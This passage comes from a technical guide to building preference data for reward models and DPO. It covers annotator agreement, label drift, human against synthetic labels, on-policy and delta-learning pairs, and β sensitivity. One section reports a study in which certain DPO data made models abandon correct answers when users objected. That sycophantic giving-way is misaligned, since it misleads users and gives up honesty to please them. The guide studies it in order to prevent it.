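When there is a standard, asking several people improves the label. Suppose each annotator is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two annotators then agree on 62.5% of pairs, close to the 63% that Anthropic reported for its 2022 data. With three annotators per pair:

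- all three are right on 0.75³ = 42.2% of pairs
- exactly two are right on 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 42.2%
- all three are wrong on 0.25³ = 1.6%

If three annotators are each right 75% of the time and make errors independently, their majority vote is right on 84% of pairs. They all agree on 44% of pairs (all right on 42.2%, all wrong on 1.6%), and those labels are right 96% of the time. On the other 56%, a 2–1 majority is right only 75% of the time, the same as a single annotator, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the other two.

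Extra labels also leave fewer pairs for the same money. Here are three ways to spend 3,000 labels under these assumptions:

| Method | Pairs kept | Labels that are right | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 3,000 | 75% | 750 |
| Three per pair, majority vote | 1,000 | 84% | 156 |
| Three per pair, unanimous only | about 438 | 96% | about 16 |

Real judges don't make independent mistakes, so a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it would be if they did. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), three language-model votes on grammar corrections matched the human consensus on 77.4% of pairs when the votes were unanimous and 57.9% when they were split. The check covered only 100 pairs, but the result makes sense because models with similar training can make the same mistakes.

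Nie and colleagues at Meta tested whether cleaner labels are worth the extra annotation. They had three annotators label each pair in a sample of user traffic and built three training sets from the labels. They trained reward models on these sets, then tested them on pairs with one randomly chosen label and on pairs where all three annotators agreed.

| Training labels | Accuracy on randomly chosen labels | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
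|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels, including conflicts | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training on any of the three sets raised accuracy by about 4 points on the unanimous test pairs, but produced no visible improvement on single labels. If Meta had tested only on single labels, it could easily have concluded that training had no effect. A different kind of reward model, which reads both responses together, gained 1.5 to 2.4 points on single labels and 5 to 6 points on the unanimous pairs.

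Errors in test labels make real improvements look smaller. If a test label is right with probability q, and its errors are unrelated to the model's, the measured gain in accuracy is the true gain multiplied by 2q − 1. At q = 0.75, a 4-point gain looks like a 2-point gain, which is easy to miss amid ordinary variation. A team with a limited budget should therefore usually collect repeat labels for the test set and single labels for training. Nie and colleagues caution that their labels recorded how engaging a reply was, and that tasks demanding factual precision may need stricter agreement in training as well.

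### Errors that don't average out

Training on single labels works if the errors are scattered, because many small mistakes in opposite directions cancel, but some errors all lean the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where the same person had rated the same or a very similar item more than once on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, 16.7% of ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points.

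The inconsistent annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by an average of 13 points. Removing them changed the majority harm judgment for 18.6% of prompts. More labels from the same pool would not have fixed this. But the consistent annotators aren't necessarily right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the others produces a better reward model. Their evidence also comes from scores. They accept that people often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. The risk of unstable preferences is greatest for close calls and questions about values.

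Labeling errors seem to do the most damage on close calls. Wu trained small reward models on Anthropic's 2022 data after swapping some of the labels. Swapping 30% of labels on the clearest pairs left the score gap between chosen and rejected responses largely intact, whereas swapping the same share on the closest pairs nearly eliminated it. Swapping 10% of labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, too little for most teams to notice, so the score gap is worth tracking as well.

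The pairs that annotators split on are often close in quality, so keeping only unanimous pairs removes some of the most informative examples along with the errors. This may be why Meta's unanimous training set did no better than single random labels.

A team can also keep the disputed pairs and trust some annotators more than others. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability from the pattern of disagreements and uses that estimate in training. The method needs several labels per pair and ideally a stable identifier for each annotator, which few public datasets have. Recording an anonymous number for each annotator takes almost no effort, but a team can't add it after the labels are collected.

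### Labels go out of date

Even good labels can become less useful as the product changes. Nie and colleagues collected labels in batches between September and December 2024 and tested each reward model on batches it had not seen. The model trained on data up to September agreed with 72.5% of the September static labels, but with 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% of those in the next three batches. Its agreement with live labels fell from 60.8% to between 50.0% and 51.3%, roughly chance level.

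Several things could have changed at once, including the users' conversations, the model versions that wrote the responses and the questions that annotators answered. The drop may look worse than it is, because test pairs from the September batch share many of these conditions with the training pairs. Still, a reward model that is right on 56% of new pairs gives very weak guidance, and testing it only on pairs from its own batch would not have revealed the problem.

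Adding new labels restored most of the lost accuracy without erasing what the model had learned. After also training on the October batch, the reward model reached 72.1% accuracy on October's static labels and kept 71.5% on September's. By the end of December, its accuracy on static labels was between 73.5% and 75.4% for every batch. Nie and colleagues credit their nearly constant annotation guidelines, which kept old and new labels from contradicting one another. This is a good reason for teams to change their guidelines sparingly, though they often want to rewrite them after every release. Before reusing an old batch, a team can train a reward model on it and test that model on a few hundred fresh labels.

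### Human and AI labels at equal cost

Fresh labels every month or two are expensive if people provide them all. A language model can label a pair for about a cent, so the useful comparison is what each source gives for the same money. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Human or Synthetic?*. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) on general helpfulness and summarising Reddit posts, using SFT followed by DPO.

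For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model played both the user and the assistant and wrote two candidate replies. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared each pair 32 times with the order shuffled, and the majority decided the label. This cost $0.0102 per helpfulness pair and $0.0194 per summary pair, against an estimated $1.30 per pair for human data. At these rates, $100 buys about 9,800 synthetic helpfulness pairs or 76 human ones.

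The models trained on synthetic data made most of their gain in win rate within the first few hundred dollars of the budget. Beyond that, Llama and Qwen levelled off on helpfulness, and Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000. The share of Olmo's replies that ended mid-sentence also rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

Human data showed the opposite pattern. With up to $1,000 of data, models trained on HelpSteer3 performed about as well as they had before training. At $13,000, or 10,000 pairs, human data overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summaries, human data never matched the best synthetic result. Qwen's win rate on summaries fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 human pairs, then recovered to 42% at about 6,000 pairs and reached 53% at 12,000.

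Mixing human and synthetic pairs didn't help. Human pairs cost about 130 times as much, so spending 90% of a budget on them still buys 14 synthetic pairs for every human one. Banerjee and colleagues therefore tried spending 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data. On summaries with Llama, the mixtures won between 52% and 56% of comparisons, while human data alone won 59% and synthetic data alone won 72%. Nearly every other mixture also did worse than the better single source. They did not test adding a small set of human pairs chosen for the cases that the synthetic data gets wrong, which is probably how most teams would want to combine the two.

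Results depended heavily on the kind of human data. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset labels one Reddit comment as better than another if it earned a higher score despite being posted later. Even after the usual data cleaning, training on this dataset made every model less helpful. Reddit users upvote jokes and highly visible comments as well as useful answers, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's replies.

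### How far to trust the comparison

All the win rates are based on the choices of an LLM judge, gpt-oss-20b, so the result depends on whether its judgements match people's. Banerjee and colleagues checked this on 50 comparisons per task, which two of them labelled by hand. They also compared gpt-oss-20b with a newer LLM judge on a much larger set of comparisons. The figures in brackets are Cohen's κ.

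| Judges compared | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B's single votes and its own majority vote | 91.9% | 88.1% |
| The two human annotators | 80% (0.58) | 60% (0.21) |
| First annotator and gpt-oss-20b | 72% (0.43) | 78% (0.56) |
| Second annotator and gpt-oss-20b | 76% (0.50) | 66% (0.30) |
| gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.8-27B | 84% (0.44) | 66% (0.30) |

The judge agreed with each person roughly as often as the two people agreed with each other. That is reassuring for helpfulness, though with 50 comparisons an 80% figure could easily be 10 points off in either direction. It is much less reassuring for summaries, because the two people agreed only 60% of the time. The check also pooled the models, so it can't show whether the LLM judge favours models trained on another LLM's labels. Such a preference would bias the whole comparison towards synthetic data.

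The summary task also has a mismatch between its judge and its human labels. The judge was told to put conciseness and clean formatting first and to ignore whether a summary sounded human, but the people who labelled the data years earlier did not have those instructions. A model that learned their preferences well could therefore still lose, so the summary result is the weaker half of the study.

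One fairly weak 8-billion-parameter model wrote all the responses in the synthetic pairs, which probably puts the synthetic data at a disadvantage. A stronger model might raise the best result that synthetic data can reach. HelpSteer3's responses came from 17 different models, so the study compares whole datasets and not only labels, and the gap could reflect the responses as much as who judged them. A cleaner test of the labels would have people and a language model judge exactly the same pairs.

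The $1.30 is a rough estimate. An earlier project paid its crowdworkers at least $60,000 for a different kind of data, and Banerjee and colleagues divided $60,000 by the number of samples. They found the same pattern at prices from $1.00 to $1.60. But every HelpSteer3 pair had three to five annotators. If $1.30 is the price of one person's comparison, 10,000 such pairs cost between $39,000 and $65,000, which makes human data look like even worse value. Subject experts would usually charge more.

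Judging accounted for nearly 99% of the cost of the synthetic helpfulness set because every pair received 32 votes. A single vote matched the majority about 92% of the time, so a team could collect fewer votes and save most of that money with only a small loss of quality.

### Where expert labels still earn their price

AI labels do well when the two answers in a pair differ clearly, and much less well when both are good and it takes expertise to see the difference. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed obviously weak research reports, so the remaining pairs were close in quality, then had 16 experts with at least a master's degree compare the long reports that were left. Three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs on average, with a Cohen's κ of 0.412, and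 all three agreed on 57.8%. Agreement was higher on law than on the arts.

When GPT-5 chose the better report directly, it matched the experts' majority choice only 59.9% of the time. Lv and colleagues used the experts' labels to train a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B, to write a scoring checklist for each question. Scoring reports with its checklists matched the experts' choice 65.7% of the time, up from 58.5% before training. The team then used these checklists as the reward for training a research assistant, which scored 49.3 on a benchmark of research reports graded by LLM judges. The same assistant scored 43.4 when trained with checklists written by GPT-5.

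Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% agreement between experts as a practical ceiling for their model. This ceiling is probably too low, because the test labels are majority votes, which are more reliable than one expert's opinion. Under the simple assumptions used earlier, including independent errors, another expert would match the majority about 78% of the time. The trained model therefore has more room to improve than the paper suggests.

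GPT-5-Thinking agreed with experts 75.3% of the time in the earlier test, while GPT-5 agreed with them 59.9% of the time here. The tests used different tasks, and the research reports were deliberately hard to tell apart, so an agreement figure from one task is not a reliable guide to agreement on another. Both tests used models from 2025, and stronger judges may do better.

A matching label can also come from poor judgement, because a judge choosing between two options can be right by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons that AI judges gave with human critiques of the same pairs. When strong judges picked the right response, their reasoning was flawed in 20–30% of cases (26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro). The method may count a valid but unusual reason as flawed, since it measures similarity to what people wrote. But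 adding this comparison to the training of new AI judges made them more accurate, so the critiques held information that the choice alone lacked.

Large errors can also go unnoticed in a cheap dataset. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of responses rated by GPT-4. People found the bug only by reading the data, months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

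For a team with a modest budget, the evidence favours using AI labels for most of the training pairs and human labels to check them. Having three annotators label each of 300 pairs from the product's traffic would cost about $1,200 at $1.30 a comparison. If each annotator is right 75% of the time, about 130 of those pairs will have a unanimous vote, enough to estimate an AI judge's accuracy to within about 7 percentage points. That estimate will be somewhat high, because unanimous pairs are usually the easy ones. The team should also read the pairs on which the annotators disagreed, to find where the guidelines are unclear and where the AI judge is most likely to need an expert's help.

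## Response pairs: a fixed set or fresh samples from the model

A label only records which response in a pair is preferred, so the choice of pairs limits what the model can learn. For example, if a support assistant apologises three times in every reply but no pair includes such a reply, even perfect labels may not fix the habit.

### What on-policy data is

On-policy data consists of responses generated by the model being trained or a very recent version of it. Responses from other models, older versions or people are off-policy. People often use these terms without separating three properties of a pair: the source of the responses, the quality gap between them, and when the team sampled them.

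*OffSeeker* (2026) trains a research agent with DPO on a fixed set of pairs built from the model's own responses, which were generated once, before DPO began. The SFT model made several attempts at each task, and the developers paired the two best with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs after filtering.

Online DPO samples new responses throughout training. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the current model generates several responses to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The best and worst responses form a pair, and the DPO loss updates the model before it generates the next batch. A third recipe, delta learning, takes the responses from two other models and assumes that the larger model's response is better.

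| Recipe | Who writes the responses | What creates the gap | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker | The SFT model | Best attempts against worst | Once, before training |
| Online DPO | The model in training | Highest score against lowest | At every step |
| Delta learning | Two other models | Larger model against smaller | Once, before training |

Whether the trained model wrote a response is only a rough test of whether the response is on-policy, because another model may write something the trained model could easily have written. *P²-DPO* (2026) therefore counts a response as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than a negligible probability. The model's own samples also become less representative of its outputs as training changes it.

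### Why unfamiliar responses teach little

Suppose a customer asks to cancel an order, and the model writes a curt reply 60% of the time and a warm one 39% of the time. A pair that labels the warm reply as preferred compares two replies the model often writes. If training moves Δ from 0 to 1, the odds of a warm reply over a curt one increase by a factor of 2.7, and the warm reply's share rises to about 63%, a change customers would notice.

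Suppose a pair prefers a poem to an insult, and the model initially gives each a log-probability of −100. DPO might raise the poem to −70 and lower the insult to −120. Δ is then 50, and at β = 0.1 the loss is only 0.007. The size of the update from a pair is proportional to σ(−βΔ), which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007, so further training on this pair would change the model very little. But the poem's probability is still about 4 in 10³¹, and customers would see neither response before or after training.

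The formula for the best model gives the same answer. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 2 points raises the poem's log-probability only from −100 to about −80.

*P²-DPO* makes the stronger claim that DPO cannot teach responses the reference model would never write, because the gradient vanishes. This holds in the limit of zero probability, but real models give every piece of text some probability, and every pair starts at Δ = 0, where its update has full weight. The poem pair therefore does change the model, including the replies it does write, because the same weights produce every response. Much of the effect of training on other models' responses must come from these indirect changes, which are hard to predict.

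One remedy is to run SFT before DPO so that the chosen responses are already familiar to the model. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), which trains a small model on a larger one's answers, proposes doing this SFT on the easier questions. This fits the earlier finding that DPO could not teach a base model to write worked mathematical solutions without some SFT.

The other remedy is to use the model's own responses. *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) used EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter European model, to write 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts per language. A reward model scored the responses. The highest scorer became the chosen response, and a poor one, not necessarily the worst, became the rejected response. After DPO, the model won between 53.8% and 58.4% of comparisons with its starting version across seven languages according to one LLM judge, and between 51.1% and 56.9%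 according to another. The benefit shrank when other models' responses replaced its own.

### Delta learning: the gap against absolute quality

Results on delta learning seem to contradict this. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can learn from the gap between two responses even when both are worse than what it already writes. They first tested this on an easily counted feature, the number of bold section headings in a reply. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 before training.

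| Training data | Headings per reply afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on replies with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings against 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the example. DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the two responses and far beyond either one, until it turned nearly every word into a heading. A pair shows which way to change but not how far, which is useful for accuracy but harmful for a trait like the number of headings.

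Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. The original recipe used responses from many strong models, and judging them with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues used only two small models and always chose the response from Qwen 2.5 3B over the one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 using the original data. GPT-4o also chose the 3B model's response in 80.5% of the pairs.

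Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, gains grew with the average quality gap between chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. The absolute quality of the responses still mattered. When the chosen responses came from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than Tülu, the gain was smaller than the gap would suggest. When the chosen responses came from Qwen 72B and the rejected ones from Qwen 32B or 14B, training made Tülu worse. The log-probabilities of both responses fell in those runs, and the researchers suspect that Tülu was learning to avoid good behaviour, since both responses were better than its own. The gap therefore matters most when the responses are close in quality to the trained model's own.

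The gap in ability between two models differs from the gap in quality between their responses in a given pair, since the weaker model sometimes writes the better answer. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied these two gaps separately for reasoning tasks. They used a 3-billion-parameter model to write every rejected response and increasingly strong models to write the chosen ones. Scores on mathematics, the subject of the training data, barely changed, while scores on science and code kept improving.

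Whether the answers were correct mattered surprisingly little. Lee and colleagues trained on all four combinations of right and wrong answers in the preferred and rejected responses. The starting model scored about 71.1% on mathematics, and the four trained versions scored between 71.9% and 73.0%, including the one trained to prefer wrong answers to right ones. They conclude that the model learned mainly from the quality of the reasoning. The gains are small enough that training on that kind of text may also help a little, regardless of which response is labeled as preferred.

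### When the writer gives away the label

If one model writes every chosen response and another every rejected one, a model can lower its DPO loss by learning to tell the writers apart. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put a number on this shortcut. Take any surface feature, such as a heading, that appears in a share p_c of the chosen writer's responses and p_r of the rejected writer's. Guessing the label from that feature alone is right with probability

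1/2 + 1/2 × |p_c − p_r|

If the larger model uses headings in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 20%, headings alone predict the label 80% of the time. More data doesn't help, because the new pairs have the same pattern. If the responses come from many writers and the judge ignores headings, the differences tend to cancel out.

Length was the most obvious clue to which response was chosen. In pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, the chosen response was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in a dataset with many writers and an LLM judge. The two OLMo 2 pairings had almost no length difference but still gave poor results. For one of the pairings studied, a simple classifier using only formatting perfectly separated the chosen from the rejected answers to mathematics questions.

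Training on the judged dataset raised OLMo 2 1B's scores by an average of 4.8 points across four benchmarks, while training on datasets from single pairs of models lowered them by 0.14. Curci and colleagues did not remove the giveaway features and retrain, so their evidence that these features caused the difference is indirect. They also tested a weaker remedy, which drew responses from nine models and used the models' benchmark rankings instead of a judge. This raised Gemma 2 2B's average gain from 0.82 to 2.00 points and helped two of the other three models, but the gains remained well below those from the judged data.

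This conflicts with the Tülu result, and with a second test in which Geng and colleagues matched the results of judged data on OLMo 2 7B. The two groups used different models to write the responses and mostly trained different models, and Curci and colleagues did not rerun the Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B pair that had worked best. Delta learning seems to depend on the choice of writing models more than the original claim suggested, so a team should compare it with judged pairs on its own model before relying on it.

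### Behaviour that the pairs never show

Writers can also pass on behaviour that hardly appears in the pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, August 2026) used 1,000 factual questions and 11 objections to measure how often a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one when the user objects, perhaps only by asking whether it is sure. Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

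About half of the DPO data came from one pair of models, with Qwen3 32B writing every chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models and picked the chosen and rejected ones. Training on the single-pair half alone produced a switching rate of 35%. Training on the judged half alone raised the rate less than half as much as training on the full dataset. When the labels in the single-pair half were swapped, the rate fell to 0.6%.

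The prompts and responses looked harmless. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 examples. The chosen responses agreed with the user about as often (5.9%) as the rejected ones did (6.4%).

When one model writes all the winners and another all the losers, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of the ratio between the first model's probability for a response and the second's. Here Qwen3 32B writes the winners and Qwen3 0.6B the losers. Under pressure, the larger model gives way 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, so this reward is high for replies that give way, even though no pair contains one.

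Blank and colleagues tested the idea by training 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers. The log of the ratio between the writers' switching rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Larger models in these families also tend to switch more, so the ratio rises with the gap in ability, and 15 models are too few to fully separate the two effects.

Filtering out the 60,000 examples that a detection method flagged as most responsible did not lower the rate. About 75,000 random examples reproduced the full effect, so a team could discard 70% of the data and still get it. Six other methods that learn from contrasts between good and bad responses raised the rate at least as much as DPO did, while SFT on the chosen responses alone raised it less than half as much as DPO.

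Tülu 3's original judged data slightly lowered its switching rate, but regenerating that data with the two Qwen3 models as writers more than doubled the rate. The study covers models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of agreement, but the mechanism isn't specific to agreement. Before generating pairs, a team can test each candidate writer for the habits it wants to avoid and favour writers that show them at similar rates. If the trained model writes both responses, the writers don't differ, so only the judge's preferences can tilt the data.

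### Choosing which pairs to label

Sampling from the current model produces far more candidate pairs than a team can afford to label, so the team may want to label only the most informative ones. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with picking pairs at random under the same labelling budget, using online DPO and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Its selection method first picks the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, then the pairs in which DPO's implied rewards differ most.

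Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, even when GPT-5 models supplied the labels, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. This is probably because the model's own samples are already relevant, so a small random set covers its typical outputs well. The exception was Gemma 2B trained for harmlessness. Some runs using random pairs collapsed, and their average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the judge, while runs using active selection stayed within half a point of their starting accuracy. Oh and colleagues tested only one active selection method, so their results support starting with random pairs but don't prove that active selection never helps.

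Selecting pairs by the size of the quality gap looks more promising. Lee and colleagues had an LLM judge rate the reasoning in 16,500 existing pairs, and training on the 5,000 with the widest gaps matched or beat training on all of them. This saves only training time, because the judge still had to rate every pair.

A common way to choose prompts is to favour those with the lowest average reward, on the theory that they are the hardest. At Meta, Nie and colleagues found that long conversations scored lower for reasons unrelated to difficulty, so this method over-represented role-play and romantic prompts fourfold. They instead chose prompts on which the model's responses varied widely in score, which suggests that the model can answer well but often doesn't.

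### DPO and online RL compared

The main practical difference is how much has to run at once:

| | DPO on a fixed set | Online DPO | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Value model | No | No | No | Yes |
| New responses during training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What each prompt contributes | One stored pair | Usually the best and worst samples | Every sample's score | Every sample's score |

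**Memory.** A 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. DPO with stored reference log-probabilities loads only that model. GRPO also loads a reference model and a reward model, which brings the total to 420 GB if both are the same size. PPO adds a value model, for a total of 560 GB. Every method needs more memory for training. A smaller reward model narrows the gap between DPO and the other two methods.

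Online RL generates new responses in every run, which is slow because the model writes one token at a time. A fixed set avoids this work only if the responses already exist. The EuroLLM experiment generated 1.28 million responses per language to build 20,000 pairs. An online run over the same prompts with 16 responses each would generate 320,000, so it would take four such runs to generate as many.

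A fixed set of pairs speeds up iteration because the team builds it only once. Testing five values of β with DPO takes five training runs on the same pairs, while testing them online requires generating and scoring new responses for each run as well. Lambert also considers DPO more stable and quicker for experimenting with data.

Early comparisons of DPO and PPO gave conflicting results. The DPO paper reported better results for DPO, but *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a comparison on Anthropic's 2022 data in which GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with 28% ties. These comparisons used older models and weaker judges, so they are a poor guide to a choice in 2026.

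More recent evidence suggests that using the model's own responses matters more than sampling new ones throughout training. Zhang and colleagues found that an online version of preference training did no better than DPO on a fixed set of the model's own samples, although they tested only models of 3 and 9 billion parameters. Lambert expects online RL to reach better peak performance because a fixed dataset can cover only so much, and says DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one.

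### Meta's live tests

Two A/B tests with real users of Meta's chat characters compare online methods, and the larger effect came from changing the prompts. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model with RL on two sets of conversations, one from the latest deployed model's traffic and one from earlier versions. The model wrote fresh replies in both cases, so only the prompts differed. Compared with the older prompts, the newer ones raised engagement depth (how much active users chat) by 10.6% and engagement breadth (how regularly people use the characters) by 1.6%.

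A chat prompt can go out of date because it includes the conversation so far, half of which a model wrote. Training on old conversations teaches the model to continue from replies it would no longer write. Models also copy the style of earlier turns. When Meta removed emoji from the text that its reward model scored, the average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute the rise to emoji in the conversation histories.

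In the other test, which compared loss functions, GRPO beat online DPO by 1.52% in engagement breadth, probably because it uses every response's score. Suppose four responses score 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −3.0. Online DPO in its usual form trains on the 2.0 and the −3.0 and ignores the other two. GRPO gives the four responses advantages of about 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.7, so the two middle responses also count as better than average. A 1.52% difference from one test is small, and another product could see a different result. Nie and colleagues say that other design choices can matter more than the exact loss.

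Meta uses its DPO stage to patch safety and style problems quickly, and a fixed set of pairs still works well for this. If a deployed model starts giving replies that are clearly wrong, the team can use one as the rejected response and write or sample a better one as the preferred response. The model can learn well from such a pair because it really makes that mistake and the gap between the two responses is obvious. The team also doesn't have to build a new reward signal for each fault.

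Meta used this approach when its characters answered Hindi speakers in English. The team built SFT and DPO data from the failures in live traffic and collected extra pairs to correct the reward model, which favoured English replies. Failures on a hard test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. The figures don't separate the effects of the three changes, but correcting the reward model was probably essential, because the RL stage comes after DPO and could otherwise have reintroduced the fault.

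### How open recipes combine the two

Several open recipes from 2025 put DPO between SFT and RL on checkable answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) took good responses that no longer improved the model through SFT and paired them with much worse ones, which made them useful for training again. This DPO stage also introduced the agreement-seeking that Blank and colleagues measured, and the later RL stage did not remove it. Liquid AI's LFM2 used DPO on partly fresh responses before its final RL stage, and Lambert reports that SmolLM 3 also applied DPO to reasoning after SFT.

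NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, from December 2025, combined DPO with a related method in a single offline stage. *Rufus-Air* leaves out DPO and uses 8 to 32 servers for each RL stage. Lambert suggests that DPO helps most when a model has learned from many different teachers and behaves unevenly, and that it may add less to a cleaner training recipe.

A team without that equipment can more easily copy *OffSeeker*, which runs SFT, samples several responses per prompt from the resulting model, pairs good responses with bad ones, and trains with DPO. Repeating the sampling after each release keeps the pairs close to what the current model writes, without running a reward model during training.

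## Learning rate and β: how sensitive the results are

Even with good preference pairs, training can produce a worse model than the one a team started with if the learning rate or β is wrong. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights, and β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model. Sensitivity is how much quality a team loses by choosing a plausible but wrong value for either, such as one copied from a published recipe for a similar model. An example is the quality lost by training at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ when 1 × 10⁻⁶ would have been better. A learning rate a thousand times too high ruins any run, so it is of little use for measuring sensitivity.

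### The two effects of β

β changes the result that training aims for. Suppose 75 of 100 annotators prefer response A to response B. The average DPO loss over their labels is lowest when the model predicts a 75% chance that A wins, so σ(βΔ) = 0.75. Solving for Δ gives

best Δ = logit(0.75) / β = ln(3) / β

At β = 1, the log-odds of A over B should end up 1.1 higher than under the reference model, which makes the odds 3 times as high. At β = 0.1, the log-odds should end up 11 higher, which makes the odds about 59,000 times as high.

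Most datasets have only one label per pair. With a single label, the loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so no finite Δ minimizes it. How far the model moves therefore also depends on the learning rate and the length of the run.

β affects that speed too. The strength with which a pair pushes Δ upwards is the slope of the loss, which has size

β × (1 − σ(βΔ))

At the start of training Δ is 0, so the push is β/2.

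| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Δ for a pair preferred 75% of the time | 110 | 11 | 1.1 |
| Push at the start | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Push once Δ reaches 10 | 0.0048 | 0.027 | 0.00005 |
| Share of the starting push that remains | 95% | 54% | 0.01% |

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 to let the model move further from the reference model also cuts the initial gradient to a tenth. Plain gradient descent updates the weights in proportion to the gradient, so the model could even end up closer to the reference model than it would with β at 0.1.

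In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using plain gradient descent and one fixed learning rate. The size of the first gradient was proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range. The model drifted furthest from the reference model in the middle of that range, with a KL divergence of 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. At the smallest values of β, the model hardly changed.

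The explanation is that training on a pair effectively stops once its push falls below some tolerance τ (tau). Setting the push equal to τ gives

Δ reached = ln(β/τ − 1) / β, for β above 2τ

Kruzhilov's fit put the tolerance τ at about 0.0006. Below β = 0.0012, even the initial gradient is smaller than τ, so the model does not move. Δ peaks near β = 0.0028 and then falls as β grows. Teams normally use values above this peak, where a smaller β still means more drift. But τ is a proxy for noise, learning rate decay and run length, so the peak could occur at a higher β in a short run.

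Most teams train with Adam or AdamW, which divide each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. Multiplying every gradient by β scales the numerator and denominator equally, so β cancels. The exception is when gradients are tiny compared with a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸, that Adam adds to the denominator. Kruzhilov estimated that, at the start of training, this constant halves the updates when β is about 10⁻⁵ for one model and 7 × 10⁻⁷ for another, both far below normal settings.

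Adam removes most of β's effect on the overall speed of learning, but not its effect on how long each preference pair keeps influencing the model.

Much of this sensitivity doesn't show in the training loss, which depends only on the product βΔ. A run with β = 0.01 and Δ = 100 has the same loss (0.313) as a run with β = 0.1 and Δ = 10, although its Δ is ten times as large. Kruzhilov trained two such models on UltraFeedback with nearly identical losses on held-out pairs. Their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3 and their win rates on a chat benchmark by about 14 percentage points.

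Kruzhilov suggests subtracting ln 2 from the loss and dividing the result by β. The two runs in the example then score −38 and −3.8, which makes the difference between them visible. This rescaling doesn't change which model minimizes the loss, and Kruzhilov doesn't claim that it improves quality. A team that prefers the standard loss can record Δ and the KL divergence alongside it.

### Why published values of β run from 0.01 to 5

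Much of this range comes from a difference in units. The original DPO loss sums a response's token log-probabilities. Some recipes divide each sum by the number of tokens in the response, which makes Δ a difference between per-token averages. These averages are much smaller in magnitude than the sums, so β has to be larger to have the same effect. For example, β = 5 on averages is exactly equivalent to β = 0.1 on sums if both responses have 50 tokens, and to β = 0.01 if both have 500.

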